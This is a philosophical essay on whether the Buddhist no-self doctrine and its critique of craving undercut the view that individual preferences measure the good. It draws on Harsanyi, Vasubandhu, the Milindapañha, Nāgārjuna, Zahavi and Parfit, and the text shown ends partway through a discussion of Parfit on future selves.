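# Buddhist No-Self and the Authority of Individual Preferences over the Future

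## What do preference sovereignty and the no-self doctrine each claim?

Preference sovereignty is the view that individuals' own preferences are the final measure of what is good for them, and so of how good a future is. Economists rely on something like it when they judge a policy by what people would choose. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell builds it into a proposal for safe AI, in which a machine's only objective is to realize human preferences. No-self (*anattā* in Pali, *anātman* in Sanskrit), a Buddhist doctrine roughly 2,400 years old, holds that no lasting, unified owner or controller exists behind a person's changing body and mind. Buddhists also teach that craving causes suffering and that satisfying craving is not the good. The two teachings cast doubt on preference sovereignty for different reasons.

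The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that costs nothing, never runs out and gives no pleasure. Anyone who starts taking it wakes each morning with a very strong desire for a dose, and would suffer quite severely without one. Someone who takes it every day will, over a lifetime, satisfy thousands of strong desires that she would otherwise never have had. Most people don't think this makes her life better, but they disagree about why.

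### Theories of well-being

Philosophers use *well-being* to mean what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful for getting something else. Hedonists hold that it consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The addict doesn't enjoy her mornings, so on this view they add nothing to her well-being. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. A drug that brings no joy is probably not one of these things.

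Preference-satisfaction theorists (philosophers more often say "desire theorists") hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. What she wants has to actually happen; feeling satisfied is not enough. One argument for this comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user perfect illusions, such as that of writing a great novel. Someone who wants to write a novel does not want just the illusion of writing one. Economists had a more practical reason to focus on preferences, which was that they could not easily measure pleasure but could observe people's choices and infer preference rankings from them.

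The addict is a problem for the simplest versions of desire theory, which imply that her life improves a little each morning because every satisfied desire adds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes several revisions that desire theorists have tried. One gives priority to desires about a person's life as a whole, so the addict's wish not to be an addict outranks her morning desires. But a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood might turn down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either life. His wish to stay also concerns his life as a whole, yet he might be better off outside.

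The informed-preference version therefore holds that the best life for a person is the one she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This version still faces hard cases, such as John Rawls's example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. Others conclude that wanting something, even with full information, cannot be what makes it good.

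Aristotle gave the reason behind that second reaction when he held that we desire things because we think them good. The economist John Harsanyi argued the reverse in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He pointed out that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who had no desire for company, even if they understood how useful an ally can be. On his account, friendship, knowledge and other such things are good for human beings because they share certain basic desires.

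### Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy

Harsanyi had already given preference sovereignty its classic statement in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). His principle of preference autonomy holds that, in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He accepted that people can choose badly, and he separated a person's manifest preferences from his true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought it made sense to say that a man wants what is bad for him only if this meant that the man was acting against his own preferences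 at some deeper level.

His later paper uses drug addiction as a test case. An addict may decide after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, yet give in nearly every time he feels the urge. If his wish to stop is serious (he seeks medical help, for instance), Harsanyi counts it as his real preference. If he reflects just as carefully and decides to keep using the drug, doing so is in his interest. The same rule applies to dying people. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly, and on this theory no one else's standard could show that he chose wrongly.

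Harsanyi also showed how to get from individual preferences to the value of a whole society. He assumed that each person's preferences, and the moral preferences of someone judging impartially, meet the usual conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty, so that a utility function can represent them. He added one weak moral condition: if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody has the opposite preference, the moral judge prefers A as well. From these assumptions he proved that the value of a social state, W, must have the form

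W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, with every weight aᵢ greater than zero.

If people must also be treated equally, the weights are equal. W depends only on people's preferences, and each U belongs to a separate person, numbered from 1 to n.

Harsanyi made one large exception. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, even if they would survive full information. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

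It is less clear how much say individuals keep once a theorist has corrected their preferences. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that individuals truly decide what makes their lives go well only on life-satisfaction theories, which Plant equates with the desire theory that ranks wishes about one's life as a whole. On the informed-preference theory, a better-informed version of the person decides, and that version may disagree with the actual person. Proposals for AI to follow humanity's extrapolated volition move further from people's actual preferences, because they rely on what people would want with more knowledge, better thinking and more of the character they wish they had.

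Much of the appeal of preference sovereignty is moral. It seems disrespectful to tell a competent adult that her life is going badly when it contains everything she wants, and critics call objective lists élitist for this reason. Many philosophers who reject desire theories still accept a "resonance constraint", on which nothing makes a person better off unless she has, or would have under suitable conditions, some favourable attitude towards it.

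Humility about what is good for other people supports the same conclusion. G. E. Moore wanted to maximize mental states of intrinsic worth. Harsanyi objected that Moore had no clear criterion for identifying those states and no proof that people who did not already pursue them ought to do so.

Preference sovereignty is also meant to be neutral between ways of life. Russell, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, says it is a misunderstanding that he wants to install a single idealized value system in machines. Phillips and Schaefer, in *Annihilation of Desire in Jain Ethics*, note that preference-based accounts are meant to accommodate as many conceptions of the good life as possible, partly by avoiding metaphysical questions. They test this neutrality on Jainism, an Indian religion that teaches reincarnation and aims at the end of desire. The test is fair because a person who believes that her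 desires keep her suffering already disagrees with any theory that says satisfying them makes her life good.

### Criterion, evidence and authority

A preference can play three roles in an argument. It can be the criterion of the good, so that an outcome is good because somebody wanted it. It can be evidence of the good, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Or it can have authority, meaning that it determines who may decide, regardless of how good the outcome is. Harsanyi's principle concerns the first role.

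The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012) that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2011), he proposes that economists can still use preferences as evidence of well-being without first settling which theory of well-being is correct. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out three conditions for this. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and be choosing with their own good in view. Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic fails the first condition, and someone who gives her only sandwich to a hungrier stranger fails the third.

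Hersch objects that other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys, can pass similar tests. When these measures conflict with people's choices, Hausman's account gives policy-makers no reason to trust the choices more. That seems right, and it matters for the Buddhist case because a Buddhist will say that ordinary people fail the second condition, competence, nearly all the time.

Authority is also separate from well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold a very élitist view of what is good for people and still hold a strict liberal view that forbids all paternalistic interference. On some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to doing so. Hersch similarly argues that officials in a democracy may have reason to carry out the will of the people apart from any benefit to them.

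Harsanyi also accounted for freedom, but he did so by giving free personal choice a positive utility of its own, because people value it. This makes freedom one more thing people prefer, and it does not by itself give anyone a right to decide.

The addict's case shows that a preference can play one of the three roles without the others. One could think that the daily dose does her no good, and that her request for it is weak evidence of her interests because the drug itself produces the desire, yet still hold that nobody may lock the drug away from her.

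### The Buddhist background

The Buddha, Gautama, taught in north India around 450 BCE. By tradition he left home to look for an end to suffering, studied with wandering ascetics, found their teachings unsatisfactory and reached awakening through his own insight and meditation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha* entry, he and other seekers of his time believed that living beings are repeatedly reborn, that good and bad actions have consequences for the person who does them (karma), that this cycle is inherently unsatisfactory, and that release from it requires overcoming ignorance about one's true identity. Some seekers concluded that each being has a separate self, others that there is a single self identical with the essence of the cosmos. The Buddha held that the ignorance lies in the thought of "I" and "mine".

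Buddhists summarize the Buddha's teaching in the four noble truths: there is suffering, it has an origin, it can cease, and there is a path to its ceasing. The word for suffering, *dukkha* in Pali and *duḥkha* in Sanskrit, covers much more than pain. The first sermon's list of what counts as suffering begins with birth, ageing, illness and death. The seventh item is "not to get what one wants is suffering", and the eighth and last is a person's whole body and mind, so far as they are subject to clinging. A defender of preferences could agree with the seventh item, but the disagreement begins with the eighth, which extends dukkha to people who do get what they want.

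Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, explains the most influential Buddhist classification of suffering. Explicit suffering is ordinary pain, such as a stubbed toe or an embarrassment. The suffering of change comes with pleasant experiences, because craving makes their ending painful. Conditioned suffering is the insecurity of any unawakened experience, even a neutral one, because it depends on many causes that nobody controls. Someone who always gets what she wants may avoid much explicit suffering, but her pleasures still end and her situation still depends on those causes.

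The origin of dukkha is craving (*taṇhā*), a grasping desire rooted in the sense of self. In Harris's example, an awakened person and an ordinary person both feel pleasure when they see an apple, and both can enjoy its taste. But the ordinary person takes the apple for a lasting object and herself for its lasting owner, so she craves it, clings to it and resents anyone who claims it first. Buddhists hold that other motives, such as *chanda*, the wish to act or to bring something about, can be wholesome.

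Buddhists find five groups of events, called the aggregates, in place of a self. These are body, feeling, perception, volitional formations (intentions and similar mental factors) and consciousness. A person is conventionally real, as a chariot is. "Chariot" is a convenient name for parts in a certain arrangement, and "person" is one for a connected series of events with no further entity behind it. On this view, rebirth continues the series without a self travelling from one life to the next. Awakening is the insight that ends the illusion of self and, with it, craving. The resulting freedom is nirvana.

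Buddhism has never been a single doctrine. Buddhists passed on the early discourses orally for several centuries before writing them down, and later sects disputed which sayings were authentic. Theravāda, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, is based on the Pali collection. Its ideal is the *arhat*, a person who has ended craving and will not be born again. Mahāyāna Buddhism developed in India from about the first century CE and spread to Tibet and East Asia. Its ideal is the bodhisattva, who seeks awakening to free all beings from dukkha. Its most quoted writer on ethics is the eighth-century monk Śāntideva. Both traditions praise compassion, but the bodhisattva's goal includes ending everyone's dukkha, so Mahāyāna writers have more to say about what a good future for everyone would be.

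None of these thinkers wrote systematic ethical theory in the manner of Aristotle, Kant or Mill. Modern philosophers have read their advice, arguments and imagery about how to live as several different theories. Harris finds that Buddhist writers do not clearly distinguish what is good in itself from what is good as a means, so hedonism, a desire theory and an objective list theory could each fit the texts if suitably restricted. Any Buddhist case against preference sovereignty is therefore a modern reconstruction and must be defended with arguments, since the texts alone do not settle the matter.

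### Two separate lines of attack

Buddhist psychology connects the two teachings, because the illusion of self feeds craving and craving produces dukkha. But they raise separate objections to preference sovereignty. The first is that we normally defer to a preference about a life because it belongs to the person living that life, and if no lasting owner exists, that deference needs some other basis. The second is that even if a permanent self owned every preference, getting what it craved might do it no good.

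The objection to craving can succeed without the doctrine of no-self. *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts* (Framarin and Harris, 2021) shows that Hindu writers who firmly believe in a self criticize desire just as severely. In the *Bhagavad Gītā*, a Hindu scripture, the god Kṛṣṇa describes a sequence in which no step depends on the self being unreal: fixing one's attention on objects leads to pleasure in them, then to desire, anger, bewilderment, confusion of memory and ruin.

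Framarin and Harris also find a limit to this objection. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti held that the Buddha acted from compassion, a motive free of error. A Buddhist might therefore accept a theory on which well-being consists in satisfying motives grounded in knowledge. This theory would resemble Harsanyi's but set a far higher standard for being informed.

The no-self objection can likewise succeed even if the attack on craving fails. Someone could accept that a person is only a series of events and still count every satisfied desire as good, much as one can count every pain as bad without asking whose it is. She would keep the preference theorist's account of what is valuable, but she would still have to explain why each person should have a special say over one series of events.

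## What are the Buddhist arguments that there is no self?

Buddhists argued for about a thousand years against the existence of a self, meaning an entity that lasts through all of a person's changes, possibly over many lives, and that owns or directs her body and mind. Few people today would say they believe in such an entity, but many talk about "my body" and "my feelings" as if someone separate from both had them.

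### The Discourse on the Not-Self Characteristic

By tradition, the Buddha gave his second discourse (SN 22.59 in the Pali collection) in a deer park near Vārāṇasī, a few days after his first and to the same five monks. In it, he makes the same two arguments about each of the aggregates in turn.

The argument from lack of control comes first. If the body were self, he says, it would not lead to affliction, and a person could say "let my form be thus" and have it so. As premises and conclusion:

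1. If an aggregate were a person's self, she could make it the way she wants it to be.
2. She cannot do this with any of the five aggregates (her body falls ill, for example).
3. Therefore none of the five aggregates is her self.

He then argues from impermanence. He asks the monks whether the body is permanent, and they say that it is not. They agree that what is impermanent is suffering, and that it is not fitting to regard something impermanent, suffering and subject to change as "this is mine, this I am, this is my self". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces this to a shorter argument:

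1. If there were a self, it would be permanent.
2. None of the five aggregates is permanent.
3. Therefore there is no self.

"Permanent" here means lasting at least several lives, because one function of a self would be to make the person who is reborn the same as the person who died. The Buddha rules out the body because it lasts only one life, and the mental aggregates because they depend on contact between a sense and its object and last no longer than that contact. Someone who doesn't believe in rebirth can reject the first premise and say that her self lasts eighty years. But her feelings and perceptions don't last that long either, so she would have to identify herself with her body or with something not on the list.

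The shorter argument leaves out suffering. The translator's note in dhamma.gift's *The Characteristic of Nonself* explains that the Buddha argues from impermanence and suffering together, and that his question about what is "fitting" is partly about whether it is wise to identify with things that change and disappoint. Some modern readers conclude that he was giving practical advice, not denying that anything exists. Nearly all classical Indian philosophers, Buddhist and Hindu, took him to be denying the self outright. To stand without the Buddhist theory of craving, that denial has to rest on the shorter argument.

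### The king and his realm

The control argument returns in *The Shorter Discourse to Saccaka* (MN 35) as an argument about sovereignty. Saccaka, a debater who boasts that even a tree stump would shake if he argued with it, brings five hundred members of the Licchavi clan to watch him defeat the Buddha. He argues that good and bad deeds need a self to rest on, just as plants need the earth to grow. He says that each of the five aggregates is his self.

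The Buddha asks whether a king has the power to execute, fine or banish people he has sentenced in his own realm. Saccaka says yes, and adds that even the governing assemblies of clans have this power. The Buddha then asks whether Saccaka has such power over his body, so that he can say "may my form be thus". Saccaka twice says nothing, and answers "No" only after a spirit with an iron thunderbolt appears above him, ready to split his head. He then gives the same answer for the other aggregates.

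Saccaka may not have had to concede. If ruling means only that one's commands often take effect, people do rule their aggregates to some extent, since they can raise an arm or turn their attention to a sum. If ruling means that every command takes effect, nobody rules her aggregates, but no king rules his realm either, since he can't end a drought or make his subjects love him. Saccaka could have replied that a self with limited power is still a self, so a lack of complete control doesn't show that there is no self.

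The analogy works better as a point about what the aggregates are like than about what a person can do with them. A king can banish a criminal, but nobody can order an illness, a bad mood, a belief or a want to leave. An addict who wishes to be free of his craving cannot command it to stop. He can act on it indirectly by going to a clinic, much as a king governs through officials, but the clinic helps by changing the causes of the craving, which is how Buddhists think all change in a person comes about.

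The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a different defence of the argument. Some Indian philosophers held that nothing can act on itself, just as a knife cannot cut itself. If they were right, a self whose function was control could never try to change itself. A person can want to change any of her aggregates, so none of them is the controller. The Sāṃkhya school of Hindu philosophy agreed that no aggregate is the controller, but concluded that the controller must lie outside them. A Buddhist can answer that no single thing controls all the parts of a person, because the parts take turns controlling one another. A resolution made in the morning may weaken an urge in the afternoon, and tiredness may weaken the resolution by evening.

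### Could the self be something other than the aggregates?

Sāṃkhya philosophers found a gap in both arguments. Even if no aggregate is the self, it follows that there is no self only if a person consists entirely of the aggregates, and the discourse does not contain that premise. Miri Albahari and other philosophers are right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the Buddha never categorically denies a self beyond what people can observe. According to a translator's note to *The Five (Brethren)*, another version of the same discourse, several other discourses point to a kind of consciousness outside the consciousness aggregate.

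However, the Buddha probably did think that the list was complete. In one discourse he compares people who posit an unseen observer within the mind to a man who longs for the most beautiful woman in the world and believes she exists only because there must be one. In another he rejects some priests' claim to know the path to union with Brahman because none of them has ever seen Brahman. But his dislike of unobservable things is not an argument against their existence.

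Vasubandhu, a monk of the fourth to fifth century CE, supplied one. He was the leading systematizer of Abhidharma, the scholastic literature that analyses the world into basic physical and mental elements, and he devoted the last chapter of his *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya* to the self. Stcherbatsky (1919), in *The Soul theory of the Buddhists*, translated the chapter into English. Its main argument is as follows:

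1. We know that something is real either by perceiving it or by inferring it from what we perceive.
2. Nobody perceives a self.
3. Nothing that we perceive requires us to infer one.
4. Therefore there is no self.

Vasubandhu argues that we can infer the faculty of sight even though nobody perceives it. A blind person and a sighted person can both face an object and attend to it, but only the sighted person sees it, so seeing must have a further cause that the blind person lacks. Vasubandhu finds no comparable reason to infer a self.

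Kellner and Taber (2014), in *Studies in Yogācāra-Vijñānavāda idealism I*, classify this as an argument from ignorance, which infers that something does not exist from the lack of evidence for it. They note that Vasubandhu never offers a direct proof and largely takes the second premise for granted. Arguments from ignorance are strong when we would expect to find evidence, as when someone searches a small room for a dog. They are weaker against a self that nobody could observe even if it existed, because the argument then depends on whether the self is needed to explain anything.

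Vasubandhu therefore works through the things a self might explain. A person remembers her past, he says, because her present aggregates are effects of the earlier ones and carry their imprint. His opponents object, in Stcherbatsky's translation, that every action needs an agent, as walking needs someone who walks. Vasubandhu describes action as a sequence in which recollection produces interest, which produces consideration, followed by effort, vital energy and finally movement. He then asks what role a self would have in this sequence.

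Vasubandhu also asked why thoughts arise in such disorder if a self directs the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* entry connects this with the fact, familiar to meditators, that nobody can keep their attention fixed for as long as they like. Hindu philosophers accepted that the mind has a momentum of its own but thought that the self had to bring it under control. Vasubandhu replied that this momentum, together with outside influences, could also explain the efforts at control. He thought that the self was an illusion, like the brown stripe that a line of ants can appear to form on the ground.

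This makes the self unnecessary but not impossible. A believer can still posit a self outside the aggregates that only observes experience. That self would have no preferences to satisfy, because wants, memories and decisions all belong to the aggregates.

### The chariot

Denying the self raises the question of what people's names refer to. The *Milindapañha*, a dialogue between the Greek king Milinda and the monk Nāgasena, contains the most famous Buddhist answer. In T. W. Rhys Davids's 1890 translation, which appears in Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?*, Nāgasena gives his name and adds that it is only a term in common use, with no permanent individual behind it. Milinda objects that in that case nobody eats the food given to monks, nobody lives a good or an evil life, and killing Nāgasena would not be murder. He asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his nails, his brain or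 any other part of his body, or one of the aggregates, or all of them combined, or something outside them. Nāgasena says no each time, and the king calls him a liar.

Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there. Milinda says that he came in a chariot, and then has to admit that the chariot is not the pole, the axle or the wheels, nor all the parts, nor anything outside them. He defends himself by saying that people use the word "chariot" because all these parts are there. Nāgasena says that the same is true of his own name. The argument can be put like this:

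1. A chariot is not any one of its parts, nor a mere collection of them, nor something apart from them.
2. People nevertheless use the word "chariot" correctly when the parts are there in the right arrangement.
3. A person is related to the aggregates as a chariot is to its parts.
4. Therefore people can use a person's name correctly although it refers to no further entity.

The king's denial that all the parts together are the chariot is puzzling. *The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha* (Anālayo, 2021) compares the Pali text with a Chinese version that seems to be older, in which the denial makes more sense. There Nāgasena asks about the wooden parts gathered together and put to one side, and a pile of parts is not a chariot. He also never says in the Chinese version that there is no person. Anālayo thinks this stronger claim is a later addition, partly because it leaves Milinda arguing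 first that denying persons is absurd and then that Nāgasena does not exist.

The third premise will not persuade anyone who believes in a soul. The *Kaṭha Upaniṣad*, a Hindu scripture, also uses the image of a chariot, but it compares the self to the rider. Taking a chariot apart does not show that nobody was riding in it. The chariot argument therefore relies on Vasubandhu's case, or something like it, to rule out such a self, but it adds an explanation of how talk about persons can be correct without one.

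### Two truths and the conventional person

Later Buddhists developed this explanation into the theory of two truths, conventional and ultimate. The Buddha may never have drawn the distinction explicitly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Theory of Two Truths in India* (2011). For Vasubandhu, a thing exists only conventionally if the idea of it no longer applies once we break it up, physically or in thought. We can break up a pot with a hammer. This doesn't work on water, but if we mentally separate its colour, shape and other properties, nothing remains for us to think of as water. Things that survive both kinds of division exist ultimately. For the Abhidharma schools, these were mostly momentary physical and mental events.

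An ultimately true statement describes how such events are arranged, while a conventionally true statement describes the same arrangement using convenient fictions such as chariots and persons. These conventions are not arbitrary. It is conventionally true that King Milinda came in a chariot and false that he came on foot, even though an ultimate description of his journey would include neither him nor the chariot.

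A conventional person is therefore a causal series of bodily and mental events that people find it useful to treat as one thing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a set of aggregates that identifies with later members of its series is less likely to smoke now and cause them much greater pain. On the Buddhist view, the convention does harm only when people come to believe in an "I" that really owns the series.

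### The Buddhists who disagreed

The Buddha said that the person who acts in one life and the person who experiences the results in the next are neither the same nor different. Most Buddhist philosophers took this to mean that persons are not ultimately real, since any two real things must be either the same or different. The Pudgalavādins ("Personalists") thought it described something real. They held that the person (*pudgala*) is neither identical with the aggregates nor distinct from them, and that this person is reborn and eventually attains nirvana. They could cite scriptures in which the Buddha speaks of a "carrier of the burden" and refuses to tell the wanderer Vacchagotta that there is no self.

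Their main analogy was fire and fuel. Without fuel, nothing could be called fire. They argued that if fire were entirely distinct from fuel, burning fuel would not contain heat, and if the two were identical, what is burned would be the same as what burns it. In the same way, they held, there is no person without aggregates, yet the person is not simply the aggregates.

Vasubandhu answered that the person is either real in its own right, as a colour is, or only a name for a combination of things, as "milk" is a name for a combination of colour, smell and taste. If it is real in its own right, it must be distinct from the aggregates and have its own causes. If it is only a name, the Pudgalavādins already agree with him. They replied that the person exists "in dependence on" the aggregates. Vasubandhu argued that if this means we form the idea of a person by observing the aggregates, then "person"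 just refers to the aggregates. If it means that the aggregates cause the person, then the person changes whenever they do and cannot supply the continuity that the Pudgalavādins wanted. He also rejected their analogy of fire and fuel, because if fuel comes first and produces the fire, the two exist at different moments and are therefore distinct.

Vasubandhu wrote both sides of this exchange, so his opponents may have had better answers than the ones he gives them. His dilemma also assumes that nothing made up of other things can be real, which many philosophers would now deny. A heart depends entirely on its cells, but it pumps blood, which no single cell does. If a heart is real, perhaps a person is too. The Pudgalavādins would then be right about persons, but a person of this kind would still change constantly and depend on many causes, so it would not be the permanent owner that the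 Buddha denied.

### Emptiness

Nāgārjuna, who lived around 150 CE and founded the Madhyamaka school of Mahāyāna Buddhism, had already attacked the idea that some things are ultimately real. His argument applies to the parts as well as to the whole:

1. Whatever arises in dependence on other things is empty, meaning that it has no essence that it possesses by itself.
2. Everything arises in dependence on other things, including the basic events of the Abhidharma.
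3. Therefore everything is empty, and nothing is ultimately real in the Abhidharma sense.

Nāgārjuna also made this point with fire and fuel, since neither idea makes sense without the other. He applied similar reasoning to the self in the eighteenth chapter of his *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā*. If the self were the same as the aggregates, it would arise and pass away as they do. If it were different from them, it would have none of their characteristics, and we could not say what it was.

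Other Buddhists accused Nāgārjuna of nihilism. If everything is empty, they said, there is no suffering and no path that ends it. He replied that suffering can end only because it depends on causes. If it were part of the essence of things, nobody could remove it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Madhyamaka Buddhist Philosophy*, an Abhidharma philosopher can say that a suffering person is really just a collection of events, but a Madhyamaka philosopher cannot, because he thinks that nothing is more real than the conventional world and that the events are no more real than the person.

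Scholars disagree about whether the argument works. One worry is that it confuses having an identity with existing independently. A child depends on her parents for her existence but still has characteristics of her own. The status of Nāgārjuna's own claim is also unclear if there are no ultimate truths. One reply is that he denies only that there is a privileged list of basic things, and treats his own claim as true in the same ordinary sense as any other. Both schools reject the self, so rejecting it doesn't require settling this dispute.

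Candrakīrti, his seventh-century commentator, thought that other Buddhists were arguing against the wrong idea of the self. He compared them to someone who finds a snake in a hole in his house and calms himself by observing that there is no elephant. The elephant stands for the permanent soul, and the snake for the everyday sense of "I", which even animals have, although they hold no theories about souls. If Candrakīrti is right, a person could accept every argument against the soul and go on feeling and acting as before. He therefore treated the analysis of the self as a meditation exercise, to be repeated until the sense of "I" goes away. He also insisted that people should keep talking about chariots and persons in the ordinary way.

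### The minimal self

Some contemporary philosophers defend a kind of self that most of these arguments do not address. Dan Zahavi argues in *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005) that every conscious experience has a first-personal character. When someone tastes coffee, the taste is present to her in a way that it is to nobody else, and she doesn't have to work out whose experience it is. Zahavi calls this feature the minimal or experiential self. He considers it an aspect of experiences themselves, not a separate entity that owns them, and he distinguishes it from the richer self that people build through the stories they tell about their lives.

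The control argument does not refute Zahavi's view, because he does not claim that the minimal self controls anything. The argument from impermanence does not refute it either, because he does not claim that this self outlasts the stream of consciousness. His view does challenge Vasubandhu's premise that nobody perceives a self. Zahavi would agree that nobody finds the self as one object among others, but he would say that people are aware of it whenever they experience anything. Vasubandhu's answer is that a moment of awareness can appear to have a subject without belonging to one. Later Buddhists such as Dignāga accepted that each moment of awareness is aware of itself, but they did not call this a self.

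The disagreement is then partly verbal, but there is a more substantive dispute about whether a self persists over time. Zahavi holds that the same first-personal character runs through a person's changing experiences and helps to unify them. A Buddhist can reply that each experience has its own first-personal character, and that a series of similar experiences is no more a single lasting thing than a row of candles is a single flame. Neither side has a decisive argument. But even on Zahavi's account, the minimal self neither chooses what a person wants nor controls those wants.

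### Parfit's reductionism

Parfit reached a similar position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) without starting from Buddhism. He held that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and the occurrence of a series of connected physical and mental events, with no further fact about who she is. One of his arguments imagines a range of operations. In the first, surgeons replace a few of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. Each later operation replaces a few more, and the last replaces them all. The patient is clearly Parfit after the first operation and clearly not after the last, but it is hard to believe that a few cells somewhere in the middle make all the difference. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question "would this person be me?" has no deep answer, even if we know everything that happened. His view is close to the Abhidharma account of the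 conventional person, and he quoted Buddhist texts in an appendix called "Buddha's View". He was readier than Vasubandhu to say that persons exist, much as nations do, and he did not share Nāgārjuna's doubts about the events that make them up. Like Śāntideva, he drew ethical conclusions from his view.

### Which self is left?

The Buddhist arguments show that there is no permanent, unified owner who commands the body and mind. Nothing we can observe in a person lasts or has control in the way such an owner would have to, and we can explain memory and action without one. The arguments do not disprove a witness that cannot itself be observed, but they give no reason to believe in one.

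These arguments do not rule out a conventional person. On the Abhidharma account she is a useful way of describing a series of events, and on the Madhyamaka account she is as real as anything else. She can remember, plan and keep promises, and other people can tell her apart from others. Her experiences may also have the first-personal character that Zahavi describes. Her wants today and her wants in ten years' time belong to the same person because memory, habit, intention and a continuous body connect them. These connections can be stronger or weaker.

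## If there is no self, do a person's preferences lose their authority?

Most people think a woman's wishes should settle how she lives because the life is hers. If the Buddhist arguments are right, that life has only a conventional owner, since "she" is a useful name for a connected series of events. A critic of preference sovereignty could conclude that satisfying a preference benefits nobody, that a person's wishes today have no special claim on the distant parts of her life, or that the boundaries between people are too superficial for anyone's wishes to have more authority over one life than over another.

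### Does a satisfied preference need an owner?

The simplest argument assumes that a benefit needs someone to receive it:

1. Satisfying a preference is good only if it benefits someone.
2. Only a self that owns the preference could receive this benefit.
3. There is no such self.
4. Therefore satisfying a preference is not good.

One could reject the first premise, as the philosopher Mark Siderits does in the case of pain. As Harris (2011) explains in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, Siderits argues that if pains are ultimately real and persons are not, then pains exist without owners. He concludes that ownerless pain is bad, because otherwise no pain would be bad, which is absurd. A preference theorist could similarly argue that satisfied wants are good even if they have no owner.

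This works less well for preferences than for pain. A pain can be bad at the moment it hurts, but a preference usually concerns something beyond the moment, and often the person who has it. Someone who wants to finish her novel wants to finish it herself, so she would not get what she wanted if a stranger completed it after her death. If nobody lasted in any sense, no such want could be satisfied.

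The preference theorist does better to reject the second premise and say that a conventional person is enough of an owner. In *The Śāntideva Passage*, Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) defend this view from the standpoint of Madhyamaka, the school that regards nothing as ultimately real. They argue that a person can be real without being ultimately real. Only conventional agents act, so merely conventional distinctions can matter to what they do. If we could disregard whatever exists only conventionally, we could also disregard suffering.

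Siderits also keeps the conventional person, but his reason for doing so gives her preferences less authority. On his account, we treat a series of events as one person because doing so reduces pain. Someone who looks after her teeth now spares a later stage of the same series from gum disease, and nobody else is as well placed to do it. So her special concern for her own life is a division of labour, and she should drop it whenever sacrificing her own happiness would prevent more suffering overall. Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, objected that Buddhists think identifying with a lasting person causes suffering rather than relieving it. Harris replies that the suffering comes from mistaking the series for a real self, and that people can use the convention without making that mistake.

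The philosopher Setiya, in *The Philosophic Buddha*, doubts that any version of the no-self doctrine has the ethical consequences Buddhists want. On a radical version, "I" refers to nothing. That might well change how we should live, but Setiya finds the arguments for it unconvincing because he thinks "I" refers to a human being. On a modest version, people are not immaterial, or not indivisible, or not run by a chief executive in their heads. He does not see why self-concern, fear of death or attachment to other people should depend on such claims.

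This objection defeats the ownership argument. If "self" means a permanent owner, the third premise is true but the second is false, since an ordinary human being can receive a benefit. If "self" means a human being, the third premise is false. But Setiya is too quick to conclude that a modest version changes nothing. If a person consists of connections that vary in strength, some of what we base on them may also be a matter of degree.

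### Parfit on future selves

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued for this conclusion about imprudence. His reasoning can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. Only physical and psychological connections link a person now with the same person decades later.
2. The psychological connections can become weak.
3. Where they are weak, what someone does to her later self resembles what she might do to another person.
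4. It is wrong to impose great harm on another person for the sake of a small benefit to oneself.
5. Therefore it is wrong to impose such harm on one's later self, even if one prefers to.

Parfit's example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. Parfit thought that the common criticism of the boy as irrational sometimes fails, because psychological connectedness is one of our reasons for caring about our own future, and it cannot be irrational to care less when there will be less of it. He still wanted to criticize great imprudence, so he proposed to call it immoral. One reason is that the boy increases the total amount of suffering, and it is no excuse that he will be the one who suffers. Another is that he has special obligations to his future self, like those we have to our children or clients. Parfit wrote that future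 selves "have no vote" and cannot defend themselves because they do not yet exist.

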